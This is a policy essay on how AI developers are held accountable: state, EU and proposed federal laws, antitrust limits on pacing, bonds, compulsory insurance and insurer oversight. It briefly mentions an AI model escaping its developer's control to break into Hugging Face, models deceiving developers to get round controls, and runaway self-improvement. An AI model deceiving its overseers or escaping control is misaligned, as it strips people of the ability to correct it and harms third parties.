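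As of early December 2026, the investigation has produced subpoenas but no announced charges. A consent order with either company would be a full compliance agreement, with an outside assessor and fines for a breach. One reason to doubt that outcome is that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also one of four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created on 4 October to coordinate the government's efforts to keep America ahead in AI. However, states have their own consumer protection laws, and eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under such laws in mid-October.

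### OpenAI's promises to California and Delaware

OpenAI began as a charity, and for years a non-profit board controlled its business. In 2025 it wanted to turn the business into a more conventional company that could raise money from shareholders. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, oversee charities' assets and could have sued to stop the change. In October 2025 they agreed not to oppose it, in return for written undertakings. Like CFIUS, they had leverage because the company wanted something they could withhold.

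The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. Its safety and security committee can require the company to reduce a risk, even by halting the release of a model. On questions of safety or security, the company's directors must consider OpenAI's mission and disregard shareholders' financial interests. The attorneys general also receive notice of important changes to OpenAI's governance.

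A power to halt a release works even against a firm that cannot pay damages. But the committee decides whether to use this power, and no outsider can make it act. When the new structure began, nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were largely overseeing themselves. The attorneys general are more independent. Rob Bonta, who obtained the California undertakings, also sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. The undertakings cover only OpenAI, and its rivals had no similar conversion to bargain over.

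### The state laws

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its heavier duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, and they violate the law if they don't follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days. The law bars retaliation against employees who report certain dangers.

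The company can still change the framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. SB 53 therefore binds a developer to its current policy and lets it easily drop any promise that becomes inconvenient. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge while SB 53 was in force, and nothing in the law prevented this.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles the California law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and it creates an office inside the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) singles out Illinois's SB 315 among the state laws for requiring safety audits. The firm also reports that in October California adopted a process for validating AI auditors, which could in time supply the standards for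 auditors that the Accord lacks.

The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. Under SB 53, losing control of a frontier model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the Hugging Face breach injured nobody. OpenAI might still have had to report the breach under a separate heading, which covers models that deceive their developer to get round its controls. That heading requires evidence of a materially increased catastrophic risk and excludes tests designed to provoke such deception, so lawyers could dispute whether it applies. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. An intrusion into a 200-person company falls far below that threshold.

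### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, and further duties on those whose models pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The European Commission checks compliance through its AI Office. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers, and it can also require them to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

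A voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can meet these duties. In 2025 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agreed to sign all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety, and Meta refused to sign. Zvi writes in *The Week in AI Governance* that signing considerably strengthens the companies' commitments because the code comes with a means of enforcement. The Act still applies to Meta, which has to show in some other way that it complies.

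The table sets out who checks and enforces the main undertakings and laws.

| Undertaking or law | Main duty | Who checks | Who enforces | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety policy | Safeguards the company chooses | The company | Nobody directly | None |
| White House Accord | Four layers of controls and audits | An auditor the company picks | Nobody directly | None |
| OpenAI's 2025 undertakings | Safety committee with power to halt releases | The foundation's committee; two attorneys general | Attorneys general of California and Delaware | No fixed fine; court action |
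| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents | State officials who receive the reports | California's attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Similar, with incident reports in 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | New York's attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Evaluate models and reduce systemic risks | AI Office | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

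### Whether the fines are large enough

In the earlier example, a developer gained $3 billion from a breach that inspectors detected half the time, so the penalty had to be $6 billion to deter it. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. With the same chance of detection, a $1 million penalty deters breaches worth up to $500,000. California would have to prove 6,000 violations to reach $6 billion, and New York would have to prove 2,000 at its higher rate for repeat offenders.

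A fine of $1 million, together with the bad press, may well be enough to make a large developer publish a framework or file an incident report, because doing so costs very little. The fine fails when compliance is expensive, for example when following the framework would delay a model by three months while a rival is about to release its own. The developer can then pay the fine, or avoid it by rewriting the framework.

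The European fine rises with a company's revenue. Three per cent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion would be $138 million, which at a 50% chance of detection would deter a breach worth up to $69 million. The fine could reach $6 billion only for a developer with yearly revenue of at least $200 billion. The Commission's power to withdraw a model is the stronger threat for a company with many European customers, because the company would lose income from the product that the breach helped to launch.

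States also differ in how they detect violations. California relies heavily on developers' own reports and on employees willing to speak up. An audit like the one Illinois requires should find more, depending on who picks the auditor and what the auditor may see. Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and none of it is set aside for the people a violation harmed, so Hugging Face could not have used the law to recover the cost of its clean-up.

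### Promises about pace

Safety frameworks cover one model at a time, but in September 2026 the debate turned to the pace of the whole industry. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that developers coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate on it. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to match that commitment, according to the news agency ANI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down together.

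An embedded evaluator could improve on a yearly audit by raising the chance of detection. Someone who watches training as it happens can notice before a test begins that a monitor is off. But the evaluator is there at the company's invitation. Unless a contract or a law guarantees the evaluator's right to stay and to report to outsiders, the company can end the arrangement as soon as it becomes awkward.

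Coordinated slowing is meant to solve the problem that led Anthropic to drop its pause pledge. If all the leading developers slow down together, none falls behind the others. The time gained might also let public bodies catch up. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, warn that most institutions, including governments, cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. Martin, however, separates the question of whether companies should slow down from whether they will. Even executives who sincerely believe in slowing down will keep going as long as a safety failure would hurt their companies less than falling behind would.

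### Does antitrust law forbid a joint slowdown?

American antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Competitors that agree to produce less or hold back a product usually face serious legal trouble, because customers get less choice and pay more. An agreement among frontier developers to delay their next models looks, on its face, much like such an agreement.

The developers would reply that the delay is for safety. The Supreme Court heard a similar defence in 1978, in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. The society had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, claiming that such competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The court refused to consider whether that was true. It held that Congress had chosen competition as the general rule, and that a private group could not defend an agreement by arguing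 that competition itself was harmful. Developers who said they had agreed not to race because racing is dangerous would be making an argument uncomfortably close to the engineers'.

Much of what people call coordination does not involve agreeing on when to train or sell models. Competitors in many industries write joint safety standards, and courts usually weigh the benefits of such standards against the damage to competition. Developers could publish a common test for dangerous hacking ability and leave each company to decide when to release a model that passes. They can also lobby together for a law that slows all of them, since antitrust law does not punish joint petitions to government. The legal risk rises as an agreement moves from how to test a model towards when to train or sell one. The case for pacing depends on agreements about timing, because a shared test does little to remove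 the pressure to pass it first.

Amodei asked the government to waive antitrust restrictions so the companies could work together on safety. Martin thinks one could plausibly read Trump's signature on the Accord, with its promise of regular meetings, as a signal that federal enforcers would not act against such cooperation. He adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have reportedly been in talks already. Only Congress could give the companies a dependable exemption, because a signal from the White House would not protect them from private plaintiffs. Crowell & Moring report that some plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" development.

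A private plaintiff who wins an antitrust case collects three times the loss. In a hypothetical case where customers proved that a delay agreed among AI companies had cost them $1 billion, the companies would owe $3 billion. That is 3,000 times the largest fine under SB 53 for a developer that ignored its own safety framework. With those amounts at stake, a cautious general counsel would worry far more about agreeing with rivals to slow down than about breaking a safety rule.

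A developer could promise a government agency, rather than its rivals, that it will stop at a stated level of danger. The agency could then seek the same promise from every other developer. This would be a CFIUS-type compliance agreement, and it would carry less antitrust risk if the companies did not arrange the terms among themselves beforehand.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main proposal in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would replace much of this patchwork. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan divides developers by size. A "large" developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the previous 36 months. A "very large" developer has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion.

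The bill would require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements. This would close part of the gap in SB 53, because a company could still rewrite its policy, but not below the minimum. Each year developers would pay for an independent audit, publish a redacted version and send it to the government. The auditor could not have a financial interest in the developer. Unlike SB 53, the bill would count any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if no one is hurt, so a repeat of the Hugging Face breach would be much easier to classify.

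The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would also require very large developers to retain an independent verification organisation, a private inspector with a federal licence and access to unredacted records at any time. An inspector that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. Inspectors would have a good reason to be strict, because an inspector would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately safe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a proper remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

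The inspectors' standard is more doubtful. A developer passes if its precautions are adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill compares total benefits with total risk, regardless of who receives the benefits and who bears the risk. A model could therefore pass because it is very valuable to its buyers, even if strangers bear nearly all the danger and receive no compensation. A developer could also pass after skipping a cheap precaution, as long as the benefits still outweighed the risk.

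Most violations would cost up to $1 million for each day they lasted. That is far more than under SB 53, but one violation would have to last more than 16 years to reach $6 billion. The bill's strongest remedy is an emergency order, which would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the training, release or internal use of a model. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and renewal would require a new finding of danger. Defying a final order for all 90 days would cost up to $900 million. Wilful defiance would also be a crime, which would influence executives more than the fine.

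The federal attorney general and any state attorney general who opted in could sue over the ordinary duties. The Boeing case shows the value of having more than one enforcer. But the Commerce Secretary would be the only federal official with the emergency power to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. If the Secretary chose not to act, an inspector's referral would have no effect.

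### The bill after the midterm elections

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in the areas it covers, and Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Technology companies have long wanted a single national set of rules. Their trade group, the CCIA, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. That figure rests on the group's own assumptions about how fast firms would adopt AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

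*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a floor vote was possible in December. In the elections of 3 November, Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a revised bill that would preserve any state law more protective than the federal one. It would also require wider incident reporting, as well as disclosure and audits when a developer uses AI systems to help build new ones with little human involvement.

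In early December the full text had not appeared, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Any bill not passed before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 expires, so Trahan would have to reintroduce hers. She may go ahead without Obernolte, but his support would help because Democrats have 56 senators, four short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster, and lack the two-thirds majority in either chamber needed to override a presidential veto.

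The administration has also worked against state laws by other means. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. In July 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a draft policy statement under which federal law would override state laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the agency has no such authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado replaced its law with a milder one before any court had ruled.

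Other bills go further than the FRONTIER Act in some respects. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would make developers give the National Security Agency 30 days, and possibly 30 more, to examine a powerful model before release. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed pausing advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to guard against its risks. The AI Agent Accountability Act and Trahan's CLAIM Act may be the most useful to third parties. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that bills of this kind would create a right to sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking incidents. A company in Hugging Face's position could then sue without waiting for an attorney general.

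## Bonds and compulsory insurance for those who could not pay

A right to sue an AI developer is worth little if the developer has no money. Hugging Face could expect OpenAI to pay a judgment, but a two-person company or a graduate student working alone might own less than it costs to clean up after a single break-in. Governments face the same problem with motorists, builders and oil drillers, and often make them prove in advance that someone will pay for any harm they cause.

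### Minimum assets or compulsory insurance

People who can't pay for the harm they might cause have little reason to buy insurance. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. Without insurance he can lose only $30,000, so 70% of the premium for full cover would pay for losses that his victims would otherwise bear. If insurance is voluntary, the developers least able to pay for the harm they cause will therefore tend to go uninsured.

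The law can require people who could not pay for the harm they might cause to buy liability insurance, or it can bar anyone who owns less than a set amount from the activity. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) compares the two rules. A minimum-asset rule keeps out those with the least to lose, who would also take the least care. But it does not make anyone it admits more careful, and it can shut out useful work. For example, a chemical plant might be capable of millions of dollars of damage but have accidents so rarely that the expected harm is only $100,000. A rule requiring $2 million in assets would exclude an owner who could easily pay $100,000 for the risk.

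Compulsory insurance would let that owner take part in the activity if he paid a premium. Someone with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm has an expected loss of $1,000 if he is uninsured. If he has to buy $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000 before the insurer's costs, which may persuade him to give up an activity he barely values.

The effect of compulsory insurance on care depends on whether the insurer can observe that care. Suppose a precaution cuts the chance of harm from 1% to 0.9%. It saves the uninsured person $100 on average, but if the insurer can observe it, it takes $500 off the premium for $500,000 of cover. Shavell proves that if insurers can observe care, the best insurance requirement does more good than the best minimum-asset rule.

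If insurers can't observe how careful people are, compulsory insurance may make people less careful. One reason is moral hazard. A less obvious one is that paying the premium leaves them with less to lose. In a simplified version of Shavell's example, someone with $50,000 might cause $100,000 of harm, and a precaution costing $2,490 would lower the chance from 15% to 10%. Uninsured, he takes the precaution because it reduces his expected loss by 5% of $50,000, or $2,500. If he must first spend $4,000 on $40,000 of cover, he has only $46,000 left to lose, so the precaution reduces his expected loss by only $2,300 and he skips it. A rule requiring him to have at least $50,000 in assets would have left his incentive intact.

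Compulsory insurance can also prevent useful activity, because some people can't afford the premium even when the activity is worth more than the harm it risks. Shavell thinks this is less likely for firms, which can borrow against future income. For firms that endanger strangers, he favours compulsory cover for the full harm, provided insurers can observe how much care the firms take. Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, find that when people's care affects the size of an accident but not its likelihood, it can be best to ban the activity for everyone who could not pay in full.

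### Who pays whom

The simplest form of security is a cash deposit. An oil company hands the regulator the full amount before it starts work and gets the money back when it has finished safely. If it abandons a well, the regulator uses the deposit to plug it. The company can't invest the money while the regulator holds it, so a company that could earn 10% elsewhere gives up $2,500 a year on a $25,000 deposit.

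With a surety bond, the company pays a yearly premium to a surety, a firm that promises to pay in its place. If the company goes out of business and leaves damage behind, the state claims on the bond, and the surety pays up to the bond's face value. The surety then tries to recover the money from the company, which an ordinary liability insurer would not do. A bankrupt company can't repay much, so the surety has good reason to check an applicant's finances and safety record before issuing the bond, and it may demand collateral.

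In both cases the money goes to the state. A neighbour whose drinking water is polluted may benefit from the clean-up but receives no compensation from the bond. Under a compulsory liability policy, the neighbour can claim against the company, and if the company is liable, its insurer pays the neighbour up to the policy limit. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, point out that compulsory insurance does little if the law doesn't hold developers liable. An insurer that never expects to pay a claim has no reason to charge a careless developer more.

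A bond or policy offers protection only if the company that issued it can pay. The Railroad Commission of Texas, which regulates oil and gas, accepts bonds only from sureties registered with the state's insurance department. If a surety fails, the state may have to claim alongside the surety's other creditors, and the oil company needs a new bond. American states have guaranty funds that pay many claims against failed insurers, but the funds cap their payments and often exclude surety bonds.

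Cover can also lapse if the policyholder stops paying. Zwiener's *H.B. No. 3044*, a Texas bill on security for oil and gas wells, deals with this by requiring a policy for plugging a particular well to be fully prepaid. The policy must also name someone who has agreed to plug the well.

### The Texas bonding rule

The best evidence on compulsory bonds comes from Texas, where many small oil and gas producers could escape clean-up costs through bankruptcy. In 2001 and 2002 the state imposed about $5.2 million in penalties for breaking oil and gas rules but collected only $1.7 million, mostly because the companies had closed and had no assets.

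Texas first required bonds in 1991, but let producers with good compliance records pay $100 a year instead. A 2001 law removed that option. Each firm had to comply when it next renewed its yearly licence, and the renewal month depended on when the firm had first applied. Some producers therefore had to post a bond in March 2002, while similar ones had until February 2003. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used this staggered start to separate the rule's effect from the effects of oil price changes and other events.

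A firm with up to ten wells could meet the rule with a $25,000 bond. According to Boomhower's dissertation, *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (2015), sureties typically charged 1% to 2.5% of a bond's value a year, but could charge 10% to 15% or more if a firm was financially weak or had a poor safety record. The bond would cost $500 a year at 2% and $3,750 at 15%.

The online appendix to *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* estimates that the rule immediately pushed 5% to 7% of firms out of the industry, on top of the roughly 10% that would normally have left. Most of the additional departures were among the smallest producers. In the smallest fifth of firms, 28% left in the first year of the rule, compared with 16.5% the year before. In the largest fifth, about 7% left in each year. The small firms that stayed cut production by about 5%.

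Environmental damage fell as well. Departing firms left behind about 16 unplugged ("orphan") wells a month before the rule and about three afterwards. The rate of environmental violations fell by about 23%. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) adds that the small drillers with the worst records left the market, while large drillers' violations of water protection rules hardly changed. A general improvement in drilling is therefore unlikely to explain the results. Still, the environmental findings rely more heavily than the findings on departures on before-and-after comparisons, so another change affecting small firms at the same time could explain part of the drop.

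### When the bond is too small

Despite its bonding rule, Texas had nearly 8,900 orphan wells in 2025, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). At least eight had burst with brine since the previous October, which cost the state millions of dollars.

The size of the bonds is part of the reason. A producer with 11 to 99 wells could post $50,000 to cover all of them, and a larger one could post $250,000 however many wells it had. For a company with 1,000 wells, that comes to $250 a well, while plugging one costs thousands. As of the lawyer John McFarland's *RRC Sunset Review Part III*, the legislature had not revised the amounts since 1991.

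The low amounts for large producers rest on the assumption that large companies stay solvent. Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift* reports that 31 companies worth more than $50 billion filed for bankruptcy in Texas in one year of the pandemic. One bankrupt producer, Weatherly, was in the class with 100 or more wells.

Bonds on federal land were no better. The minimum was $10,000 for a lease, which might contain several wells, and in 2019 GAO warned that the bonds were insufficient. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Federal Oil and Gas Bonding* (2026) cites an estimate that, by the end of 2021, federal and tribal land had at least 15,913 documented orphan wells. The Biden administration raised the minimum to $150,000, but Cowboy State Daily's *Wyoming Oil And Gas Operators Cheer Delay Of Biden-Era 1,400% Bond Rate Hike* (2025) reports that the government has since delayed the increase.

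TIPRO (2023), a Texas producers' association, replies that bonds were meant to cover only part of the cost. The rest comes from a state clean-up fund that relies mainly on fees and taxes paid by the industry. The fund helps to pay for the damage, but unless a company's fees rise with its risk, careful producers subsidise careless ones. A claim in the polluter's bankruptcy may not cover the remaining cost either, because the company may have no money left, as the bankruptcy lawyer Kelli Norfleet points out in Haynes Boone's *A Small Oil Company Polluted Midland's Water Reserve* (2026).

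A flat bond for AI developers would have the same weakness. A $1 million bond might pay for the clean-up after a small break-in but would cover only a thousandth of a $1 billion disaster, so the amount would have to rise with the danger of the work.

### Small laboratories and individuals

Like the Texas producers, small laboratories keep accounts, occupy premises and can raise money, and an insurer can inspect them. Suppose a laboratory worth $2 million has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 million a year, but the laboratory's own expected loss is only $200. If it had to buy $100 million of cover, the premium would be about $10,000 plus the insurer's costs. That $10,000 is 50 times the laboratory's own expected loss, but only 1% of the expected harm. Cover for the whole $10 billion would cost at least $1 million a year, if any insurer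 would sell it.

Boomhower warns that companies may deliberately stay small, or hire small contractors for risky work, to avoid paying for accidents. A frontier developer could likewise move a dangerous test into a subsidiary with few assets. Requiring cover for the test itself, whoever runs it, would be safer than requiring it only of companies above a certain size.

A researcher working alone is a harder case. Much of what he gains may be knowledge or reputation, which he can't borrow against to pay a premium, so a strict requirement could stop harmless work. It would also be hard to enforce, because downloaded AI models, unlike cars, don't have to be registered.

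Suppliers could do some of the checking. A cloud company could ask for proof of insurance before renting out very large amounts of computing power, and a DNA supplier could do the same before selling dangerous sequences. A university could also be liable for its researchers' work. Shavell finds that making an employer or similar party liable tends to make people more careful if that party can observe what they do. These measures would not cover someone who works at home and needs no supplier. Shavell suggests that the fear of prison may deter people with few assets when the fear of debt does not, though prison is costly for society.

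### Putting a price on dangerous research

In *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (2017), Sebastian Farquhar, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Andrew Snyder-Beattie propose a way to handle biological research that could start a pandemic. They were responding to a dispute over experiments with H5N1 bird flu. A US government-sponsored assessment had put numbers on the risks of such work but could describe its benefits only in words, which made the two hard to compare.

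The proposed solution is to estimate only the risk and turn it into a price. The government could commission the estimate and charge for the risk, or it could require research institutions to buy liability insurance and leave the estimate to insurers. Funders and scientists would then decide whether an experiment was worth its full cost. If a project carries an expected harm of $500,000 and a safer method would answer the same question with an expected harm of $20,000, the safer method has a $480,000 advantage.

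The research proposal differs from the FRONTIER Act's test, under which a model passes if its total benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Under the proposal, even a very valuable project has to pay for the danger it creates, so its sponsors still have a reason to buy cheap precautions. But the price is only as accurate as the risk estimate, and pandemic experts disagree widely. Victims may also never be able to prove which laboratory an outbreak came from. A government charge avoids the problem of proof because the laboratory pays before anything goes wrong.

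The proposal works for a scientist with a grant, because the funder can add the premium to the budget. A lone researcher who pays for his own work has no funder to require the premium, and he can avoid it by keeping the work secret.

Open release of an AI model raises a different problem, because the developer can't recall the model afterward. Once the developer publishes the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, anyone can copy it, change it and remove its safeguards. The developer might buy a one-year policy and let it lapse while the model stays in use for a decade. As with the prepaid policy for a Texas well, the government could make the developer pay before release for many years of cover. The insurer would then have to price the risk of misuse by people it will never meet, and might refuse. Its refusal would block the release, so the government would need to decide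 beforehand whether it wanted private insurers to have that power.

### Large damages for smaller accidents

*Foom Liability* (2023), by the economist Robin Hanson, proposes a way to deter "foom", slang for a sudden runaway in which an AI system improves itself beyond human control. Hanson doubts that this is likely. Because nobody could collect damages after such a disaster, he would impose heavy damages for smaller accidents that resemble its early stages.

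His formula is *D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*<sup>*N*</sup>, where *D* is what the developer pays and *H* is the harm done. Lawmakers would choose *M*, a fixed sum above zero, and *F*, a multiplier greater than one. *N* is the number of warning signs, out of eight, that contributed to the harm. The eight include self-improvement, intentional deception, negligent monitoring by the owner and theft.

Suppose an AI agent does $1 million of harm, lawmakers have set *M* at $1 million and *F* at 2, and a court finds four of the eight signs. The developer would owe $2 million × 2⁴, or $32 million. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face could therefore be expensive even if the direct damage was modest, and developers would have a reason to reduce the particular behaviour that makes AI dangerous.

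However, damages of $32 million deter a lone researcher with $100,000 no more than damages of $100,000 would. Hanson's formula therefore works on people who can't pay only if they are required to carry insurance. Even then, the insurer would have to be able to observe the researcher's conduct, or the policy might make him less careful.

The formula is also awkward for openly released models. If a stranger downloads the weights and runs them without supervision, the stranger may be the "owner" who failed to monitor the model, and probably can't pay. The original developer is richer but may have had no way to monitor the copy. A fairer rule might hold the developer liable for misuse that it could have foreseen when it released the weights.

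### Do such rules protect large companies?

A common objection is that bonds and compulsory insurance help large companies by driving out small rivals. The Texas evidence partly supports this. Small producers left, and most of the production they gave up moved to larger firms. At the time, an opinion piece in a Midland newspaper warned that the rule could ruin thousands of "honest hardworking Mom and Pop operators".

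But some of those producers could compete only because they left others with the clean-up costs and the damage, and society gains when such firms leave the industry. The larger firms that took over most of the production had better environmental records. Boomhower also found that high-cost production fell, and that output may have been worth less than the harm it caused.

The objection is stronger for small firms that are careful. Insurers spend money assessing each applicant, which can push the premium above what the firm's risk justifies and exclude some firms that deserve to stay. This problem would be worse in AI, where insurers have few past losses to go by and may charge a newcomer a high premium simply because they know little about it. Losing competitors would also matter more in AI than in oil, because one producer's oil is much like another's, while a new AI company may offer a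 safer product or weaken the frontier developers' hold on the market.

Requiring insurance instead of minimum assets removes some of the disadvantage for small firms, since they can buy coverage for more than they own. Governments can also help firms get coverage. Cowboy State Daily's *Wyoming Fights Biden Rule Some Say Tries To Price Out Oil And Gas Operators* (2025) reports that Wyoming set aside $45 million to start a state-backed pool. The pool is meant for small producers, which make up about 80% of the state's registered operators. It would still have to charge risky producers more than safe ones to preserve the incentive to take care.

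Another answer is to exempt most small companies. Trout favours a mandate limited to a few major AI developers and to catastrophic risks, so incumbents would bear the cost. But a small company could also create a catastrophic risk by releasing a powerful model's weights, so the mandate would need to cover any developer whose model is dangerous enough.

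## How insurers change the conduct of the companies they insure

Shavell's case for compulsory insurance depends on whether insurers can observe how careful their customers are. Insurers have several ways to find this out and to act on what they learn. But scholars disagree about how much harm this prevents, and the results vary widely between industries.

### From application to renewal

Suppose a company that runs AI agents for other businesses wants liability insurance. It first fills in a long application about its systems, safeguards and past incidents, and the insurer may check some of the answers. The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, writing for the Cato Institute, describe pollution insurers that send engineers to see how a landfill is built. An insurer of AI agents could hire specialists to test the agents by attacking them before agreeing to cover them.

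Checking every answer on every application would cost too much, so insurers often check only the applications of the few customers who later make a claim. If a customer lied about something important, the insurer can cancel the policy retroactively and refuse to pay. This threat encourages honesty, but in liability insurance, carrying it out may hurt the victim, who had no part in the lie. If the company that lied is already bankrupt, the victim may be unable to collect from either the company or the insurer. A law that makes insurance compulsory should therefore specify whether the insurer must still pay the victim.

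An insurer that accepts a company sets a premium, a deductible (the part of each loss that the company pays itself) and often some conditions. Many cyber insurers, for example, insist on multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

Some insurers monitor customers after selling them a policy. Car insurers, for example, offer discounts to drivers who let a device record how they drive. Trout cites an American study in which the drivers who volunteered were already safer than average and became 30% safer when monitored. Drivers who would refuse such a device might respond less to monitoring.

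After an accident, the insurer investigates what happened and how much it should pay. Liability insurers usually run and pay for the customer's legal defence. Most policies require the customer to take reasonable steps to limit the damage, such as shutting down a faulty agent. When the policy comes up for renewal, typically after a year, the insurer can respond to what it has learned by raising the premium, adding a condition or dropping the customer.

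### When a discount pays for a precaution

Suppose a company has a 2% chance each year of causing $50 million of harm for which it would be liable. A monitoring system that costs $300,000 a year would cut the chance to 1%. It would reduce the expected harm by $500,000 a year, so it is worth having. Whether the company buys it depends on who bears the loss and how the insurer sets the premium.

| The company's position | What it saves each year with the monitor | Does it buy the monitor for $300,000? |
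|---|---|---|
| Uninsured, and rich enough to pay $50 million | $500,000 | Yes |
| Uninsured, and worth only $10 million | $100,000 | No |
| Fully insured at a flat premium | Nothing | No |
| Insured at a flat premium with a $5 million deductible | $50,000 | No |
| Insured with the same deductible and a $350,000 discount for monitoring | $400,000 | Yes |

In general, let *d* be the discount, *D* the deductible, *r* the reduction in the yearly chance of an accident and *c* the cost of the precaution. The company gains from the precaution if

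*d* + *r* × *D* > *c*

With a $5 million deductible, the discount has to exceed $250,000. The insurer can afford up to $450,000, because the monitor halves its expected payout from $900,000 to $450,000. A discount of $350,000 leaves the company and the insurer each $100,000 better off per year, and outsiders face half the risk.

Now suppose the insurer charges every customer the same premium. If half of them use the monitor, the average payout is $675,000, so the premium must be at least that. At that price, those who use it pay $225,000 more than their own risk costs the insurer, and the others pay $225,000 less. Any customer who uses the monitor can save $250,000 a year by switching it off, even after allowing for the deductible. If they all do, the insurer has to raise the premium to $900,000, and outsiders are in more danger than before.

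To give a discount, the insurer has to know that the monitor is running. Checking may be worthwhile when the possible loss is $50 million. But if the possible loss were only $5 million, the monitor would reduce the expected harm by $50,000 a year, and a $60,000 inspection would cost more than it saved. This is one reason insurers put more work into large commercial customers than into small businesses.

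Some of the best evidence on flat pricing comes from underground fuel tanks. In the late 1980s, new federal rules required American tank owners to show that they could pay for leaks, including harm to third parties. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up programmes that subsidised the cost, according to the Cato Institute's *Does Private Insurance Reduce Environmental Accidents?* These programmes did not base their charges on each owner's risk.

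*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2009) estimates that leaks became more than 20% less frequent after a state ended its programme and tank owners had to turn to private insurers. Private insurers gave owners a financial reason to close or replace bad tanks before they leaked. In one state, the paper estimates, this prevented more than 3,000 leaks over eight years and saved over $400 million.

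Trout counts the research on fuel tanks among the evidence that insurance can reduce harm on balance. But the research compares private insurance with a subsidised state programme, not with no insurance, so it is strong evidence for setting premiums by risk but weaker evidence that insurance itself reduces harm.

### Regulation or damage control

Ben-Shahar and Logue made the best-known case for insurers as regulators in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012). An insurer loses money if it misjudges a factory's risk, whereas a government inspector who makes the same mistake keeps the same salary. Insurers also compete, so one that finds a cheap way to prevent accidents can require it, lower its premium and win customers.

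Ben-Shahar and Logue add that customers usually know which precautions they have taken but not how much each one reduces the risk. An insurer with thousands of past claims can tell them. It can also turn a vague legal duty to take reasonable care into specific instructions. Where a regulator would order a precaution, an insurer charges more to companies that don't take it, so a company that can adopt it cheaply will do so, while another may sensibly decide to pay the higher premium. Ben-Shahar and Logue point to workers' compensation, which pays people injured at work. Insurers there adjust premiums to an employer's injury record, and there is some evidence that this has made workplaces safer, especially in larger firms.

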